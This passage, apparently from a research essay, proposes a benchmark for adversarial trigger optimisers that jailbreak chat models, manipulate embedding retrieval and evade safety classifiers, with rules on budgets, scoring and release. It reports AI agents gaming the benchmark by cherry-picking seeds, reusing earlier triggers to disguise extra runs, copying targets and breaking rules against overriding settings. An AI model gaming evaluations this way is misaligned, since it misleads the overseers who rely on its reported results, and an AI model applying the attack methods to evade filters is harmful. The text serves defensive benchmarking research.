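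All three tracks should use the same local models, with a wrapper that blocks the information each track forbids. The gap between tracks then measures how much the extra access helps. Each method also appears in the tracks that allow more access than it needs. RAL, for instance, belongs in the gradient ranking because an attacker who has gradients may choose not to use them.

The text-only track also needs a query limit, since commercial services charge for queries. Sitawarin and colleagues used 25,000 in some of their tests, which is a reasonable starting point.

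### Trigger length, vocabulary and starting point

All triggers have 20 tokens, use printable ASCII characters and contain no special tokens. The benchmark's own code, or *harness*, retokenises the full input before it records a loss, and a trigger that is then longer than 20 tokens is invalid. A side test at 10 and 40 tokens would show whether methods such as GASLITE, which changes many positions at once, gain from longer triggers.

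*Claudini* shows why retokenisation matters for the success check too. Its attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B reached an ASR of 100%, but the search and the final test both used token IDs. Some triggers may change when they are written as text and retokenised, and a real prompt injection usually arrives as text in an email or a web page. The 100% therefore applies to an attacker who controls token IDs, and the rate for text could be lower.

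The harness also draws a random starting trigger for each task and gives it to every optimiser. In TROPT, the optimiser receives the target and passes it to the model. In a competition, the harness should instead hold the target text and return only losses and gradients. An optimiser can then still find useful target words through its search, but it can't copy them into the trigger at the start or at its first step.

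Some methods need more than a single loss value. ADC, for example, counts how many target tokens the model still gets wrong and uses the count to decide how quickly to move from soft tokens towards real ones. The harness can return each target token's loss and whether the model ranked that token first, without revealing the token itself.

### Budgets scaled to each model

A fixed FLOP cap gives long searches on small models and short ones on large models. It is better to set the cap from a reference run, such as 500 GCG steps with 512 candidates each. With the usual FLOP estimate, a model with $N$ active non-embedding parameters and inputs of $L$ tokens gets

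$$C = 500 \times 515 \times 2NL$$

FLOPs per run. If each candidate has to be tested on ten messages, the cap is ten times as high.

The harness should calculate this number, because caps set by hand can be inconsistent. Ben-Tov and Sharif give these caps for their embedding benchmark and describe each as roughly 350 GCG steps. The last column applies the formula to inputs of 50 tokens.

| Model | Approximate non-embedding parameters | Cap in FLOPs | GCG steps by the formula |
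|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 11 million | $2 \times 10^{14}$ | 350 |
| E5-base-v2 | 85 million | $8 \times 10^{15}$ | 1,800 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 440 million | $8 \times 10^{15}$ | 350 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 7 billion | $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ | 340 |

Three of the caps fit the description, but E5's is about five times too high, which may be a misprint. If it is correct, the comparison on E5 is still fair because every optimiser had the same cap, but it covers much longer searches than the other three comparisons.

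The harness logs the best valid trigger at a tenth, a third and all of the budget. It also counts the FLOPs itself, including those of any auxiliary model.

### Default and tuned tracks

Each submission includes default settings and a search space, meaning the hyperparameters to tune and their ranges. The organisers then tune every method on the ten public tasks, using the same number of trials for each. The ranking includes results for both the default and tuned settings.

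*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for training algorithms whose external tuning rules require submissions to provide search spaces that do not depend on the workload. The equivalent rule here is one search space per optimiser for all models and domains. This prevents inventors from quietly supplying good settings for each public model, which they could not do for a hidden one. It also disadvantages methods whose best learning rate varies widely between models, but users of those methods would have the same difficulty.

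An optimiser may also adjust its own settings during a run. It then needs no external tuning and can compete on the default track, as long as the adjustments count towards its budget.

### Scoring and reporting

The primary measure within each domain is each optimiser's mean rank across tasks, based on lowest valid loss. For every comparison with GCG, the organisers add a paired test that counts each task once and an interval for the difference in loss. The benchmark should report the success checks beside the ranks, even when the two disagree.

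For each run, the harness stores:

- the optimiser's version, settings, track and seed
- the model, task and exact input tokens
- the FLOPs, queries, candidates and running time used
- the best loss at each of the three budgets, before and after retokenisation
- the result of the success check
- a cryptographic hash of the trigger.

A hash is a short code calculated from the trigger without revealing it. Anyone who later receives the trigger can recalculate the hash and confirm that the trigger is the one from the benchmark.

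### Combining the domains

Raw losses can't be averaged across domains because cosine similarity never exceeds 1, while a cross-entropy can start at 6 or higher. In this invented example, four optimisers each run on one task per domain.

| | Jailbreak loss | Embedding loss | Classifier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting trigger | 2.50 | −0.40 | 6.00 |
| Optimiser A | 0.50 | −0.90 | 5.50 |
| Optimiser B | 0.70 | −0.85 | 1.50 |
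| Optimiser C | 0.90 | −0.80 | 1.00 |
| Optimiser D | 1.50 | −0.65 | 3.50 |

*Normalised loss reduction* puts these on a common scale. If $\ell_0$ is the starting loss on a task, $\ell_a$ the loss that optimiser $a$ reached and $\ell^*$ the lowest loss that anyone has found, then

$$r_a = \frac{\ell_0 - \ell_a}{\ell_0 - \ell^*}$$

A value of 0 means no progress and 1 means the best known result. For example, Optimiser B's jailbreak score is $(2.50 - 0.70)/(2.50 - 0.50) = 0.90$. Comparisons of attacks on image classifiers have also scored each attack against the best result that any attack found.

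| Optimiser | Average raw loss | Ranks in the three domains | Mean rank | Normalised reduction in the three domains | Average normalised reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.70 | 1, 1, 4 | **2.00** | 1.00, 1.00, 0.10 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.45 | 2, 2, 2 | **2.00** | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | **0.90** |
| C | **0.37** | 3, 3, 1 | 2.33 | 0.80, 0.80, 1.00 | 0.87 |
| D | 1.45 | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |

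C has the best average raw loss, mainly because classifier losses cover the widest range. A and B tie on mean rank, although A barely works on classifiers. Normalised reduction separates them, but an average of 0.70 still doesn't show that A makes almost no progress in one domain.

A *performance profile* shows this more clearly. It gives the share of tasks on which an optimiser comes within a chosen distance of the best known result.

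| Optimiser | Within 0.05 | Within 0.10 | Within 0.20 | Within 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 33% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A's profile stays at 67% at every distance in the table because its classifier result is 0.90 below the best known result. A is still the better choice for jailbreaks and embedding models if someone can use a different optimiser for each domain, but B is better if they need one optimiser for all three. With many tasks per domain, the profile should be calculated within each domain first and then averaged across domains, so that the domain with the most tasks doesn't dominate.

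If someone finds a better trigger, $\ell^*$ falls and every earlier normalised reduction score changes. The organisers can limit this by setting $\ell^*$ from runs with ten times the normal budget, keeping it fixed for each edition of the benchmark, and allowing scores slightly above 1. Normalised reduction also doesn't measure whether an attack works. On a well-defended model, an optimiser could score 1 by matching the best known trigger even if that trigger fails.

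Some optimisers can't run in all three domains. ADC, for example, uses a count of wrong target tokens, but embedding models have no target tokens, so ADC would need a new rule for that domain. A missing result should stay blank. Counting it as last place would unfairly lower a method's overall score for a task it wasn't intended for, and averaging over the remaining domains would inflate the score if the missing domain is a hard one.

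The headline result should therefore be three separate rankings with the performance profile beside them. If a sponsor insists on a single number, the lowest of the three normalised reductions is safer than an average. On that measure, B scores 0.90, C 0.80, D 0.50 and A 0.10.

### How AI agents design attacks and game benchmarks

Many future submissions will probably come from AI agents, so the rules have to withstand automated attempts to raise the score. In *Claudini*, an agent starts with a library of existing methods and their results. It then writes a new optimiser, runs it on a GPU, reads the score and plans the next version. The random-target search allowed 100 such experiments and changed the target model whenever progress stalled.

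Most improvements came from combining and retuning existing methods. For example, the strong optimiser v82 is ADC with the gradient scaling of I-GCG-LSGM. It also sums the losses of its parallel searches instead of averaging them as ADC does, so changing the number of searches no longer changes the effective learning rate. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 independently arrived at the same combination. *Claudini* found few new ideas, and these were mostly ways to escape when a search gets stuck.

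The agents also found ways to lower the score without improving the search. In the first run against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, the best legitimate version had a training loss of 1.19. Choosing favourable random seeds and tuning around them cut this to 0.60. Starting each run from the previous run's best trigger cut it to 0.03. That last method went through 49 further variants, so the final trigger could be the result of up to 50 runs while appearing to use the budget of one.

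| What an agent did | Rule for the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Made the trigger longer than allowed | The harness counts the tokens after retokenisation and rejects longer triggers |
| Tried many random seeds and kept a good one | The organisers draw the seeds after submissions close, and trying several starts within a run uses up its budget |
| Started from the best trigger of an earlier run | Every run begins on a clean machine with no files from earlier runs, and submissions may not contain stored triggers |
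| Copied the target into the starting trigger | The harness supplies the starting trigger and keeps the target text to itself |
| Read the solutions of another agent on the same machines | Each submission runs in isolation, without network access |

The copied target is the clearest example of why one score is not enough. The method could copy any target it was given, so held-out random targets did not reveal the trick, but the prompt-injection test did. A second kind of task can therefore catch gaming that new examples of the same task miss, which is another reason to cover three domains.

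The harness has to enforce the trigger length, the compute budget and other fixed settings in code that a submission can't change, because written instructions are not enough. The prompt that *Claudini* published for its agents forbids a method from overriding these settings. If the first safeguard run used the same wording, its agent broke the rule anyway.

Hidden tasks also lose their value with repeated use. Someone who submits 200 slightly different versions and keeps the best is tuning on the hidden tasks without seeing them. The organisers can limit each group to two scored submissions per round, publish detailed results only after the round closes, and then replace the tasks. The old tasks can join the public set, where agents can optimise against them freely. *Claudini* suggests recasting some benchmarks as research environments for this purpose.

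### What to release

A public attack benchmark produces working attacks, so its organisers have to decide whether to release the optimisers and, separately, whether to release the triggers. The risks differ because using an optimiser takes a GPU and some skill, while anyone can paste a finished trigger into a message.

Ben-Tov and Sharif told the affected model providers about the toolbox and the attacks it enables before releasing it. They add that earlier toolkits for attacking image and text classifiers were also public, and that the same methods help researchers train more robust models, detect hidden backdoors and audit what models have memorised. The package's page limits its intended use to defensive research and authorised testing. Such a licence or notice won't stop a criminal, but it gives companies a clear basis for permitting the tool.

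*Claudini* released all its attacks and code too. It argues that the potential for serious misuse is limited, because the attacks are not much stronger than existing ones and need access to the model's gradients. It also argues that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone publishes them.

The point about gradients is weaker for filters than for chat models. GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Llama Prompt Guard have public weights, so an attacker can download the same filter a company uses and search for a trigger locally. The claim about strength is also hard to reconcile with the paper's results, in which the best ASR on GPT-OSS-Safeguard rose from 47.5% to 80%.

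*Claudini* also compared agents given the full library and its results with agents given only GCG and an internet connection. This comparison is relevant to the common argument that collecting published methods adds little because attackers could find them anyway. The table shows the lowest training loss each agent reached on Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Agent | Only GCG and the internet | Full library |
|---|---|---|
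| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.03 | 1.06 |

A tidy library helped these agents far more than being able to search for the same papers. The experiment appears to have used one run per condition, and the agents given only GCG were not told to look for other methods. Even so, it suggests that toolboxes and leaderboards help anyone who has an agent, including both attackers and defenders. Defenders have more to gain from a shared standard because they need to compare results with each other.

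Keeping new optimisers secret would probably achieve little now that large libraries are public. *Claudini* used five A100 GPUs per run. GPT-5.5 took about 19 minutes per experiment, so 100 experiments take around 32 hours. Kimi K2.6, used through a 20-dollar subscription, did as well as Opus on held-out targets. An attacker with that equipment could find a comparable optimiser within days. The case for delaying a new method's release would be better if the method were much stronger than anything an agent can build from public parts.

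The case for restricting triggers is stronger. Anyone who has a trigger against a named filter can use it immediately. The developer can release a corrected filter, but can't change the copies that companies have already downloaded. Most readers of a benchmark need only the scores, and the few who need the triggers to check a result or train a defence can ask for them.

A reasonable policy is to give affected developers 90 days' notice before publishing the code of submitted optimisers. The organisers publish losses, success rates and hashes for every run, but share triggers for harmful instructions and for named filters only with researchers they have vetted. This slows independent checking and lets the organisers refuse critics, so at least one outside group should hold a full copy.

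The choice of tasks can also reduce the conflict. A trigger that makes a model print ten random tokens, or that raises the rank of a harmless sentence in search results, can be published without restriction. The embedding tasks should therefore plant harmless messages, which makes no difference to the optimiser's search. An additional public test on random targets would give researchers a complete set of triggers to study, and would show whether methods that do well on it also do well on jailbreaks.

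### The cost of a minimal version

A minimal version could compare eight optimisers: GCG with 512 candidates, GCG with 128 candidates, MAC, PAL, I-GCG-LSGM, TAO, RAL and random search. All eight can run in all three domains. This comparison would test whether PAL leads because it uses smaller batches, and it would include the leading methods from both large benchmarks. Someone would first have to port I-GCG-LSGM and TAO to the shared codebase and check them against the original implementations.

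Each domain has two models, one public and one hidden, and 50 scoring tasks with one seed each. The budget can be a third of the full cap, since the jailbreak ranking at that point was almost the same as the final one. For 8-billion-parameter chat models, this is about $10^{17}$ FLOPs per run. The small embedding models and classifiers need between $7 \times 10^{14}$ and $1.5 \times 10^{16}$.

For tuning, each optimiser gets 20 trials on five tasks with the public model. The best four settings and the defaults then run on five new tasks, and the winner and the defaults run on five tasks with the hidden model. Starting with shorter trials to save compute would be unwise here, because a tenth of this smaller budget allows only about 17 GCG steps.

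| Part | Jailbreaks | Embedding models | Classifiers | Total FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default track | $8.0 \times 10^{19}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ | $9.4 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Tuning | $1.1 \times 10^{20}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{18}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{19}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Tuned track | $8.0 \times 10^{19}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ | $9.4 \times 10^{19}$ |
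| Total | $2.7 \times 10^{20}$ | $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ | $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{20}$ |

The total compute is about 40% of the maximum for the existing jailbreak benchmark, which tested more optimisers without tuning them. At $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs per hour, roughly the speed measured in the GCG timing test, the new benchmark would take about 1,000 GPU-hours, or six weeks on one GPU. Embedding the 8.8 million passages of MSMARCO with both retrieval models adds less than $10^{18}$ FLOPs, and generating the responses for the success check adds even less.

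Jailbreaks account for 86% of the compute. A group with a single GPU could leave them out and run the other two domains, with tuning, in about a week. That would still produce the first controlled ranking of recent optimisers on class-head classifiers.

With 50 tasks, a sign test corrected for seven comparisons against GCG has about an 80% chance of detecting an optimiser that beats GCG on 75% of the tasks. It would often miss smaller advantages. If there is money for more runs, the best first use is to add embedding and classifier tasks, because doubling both would raise the total cost by about 10%.
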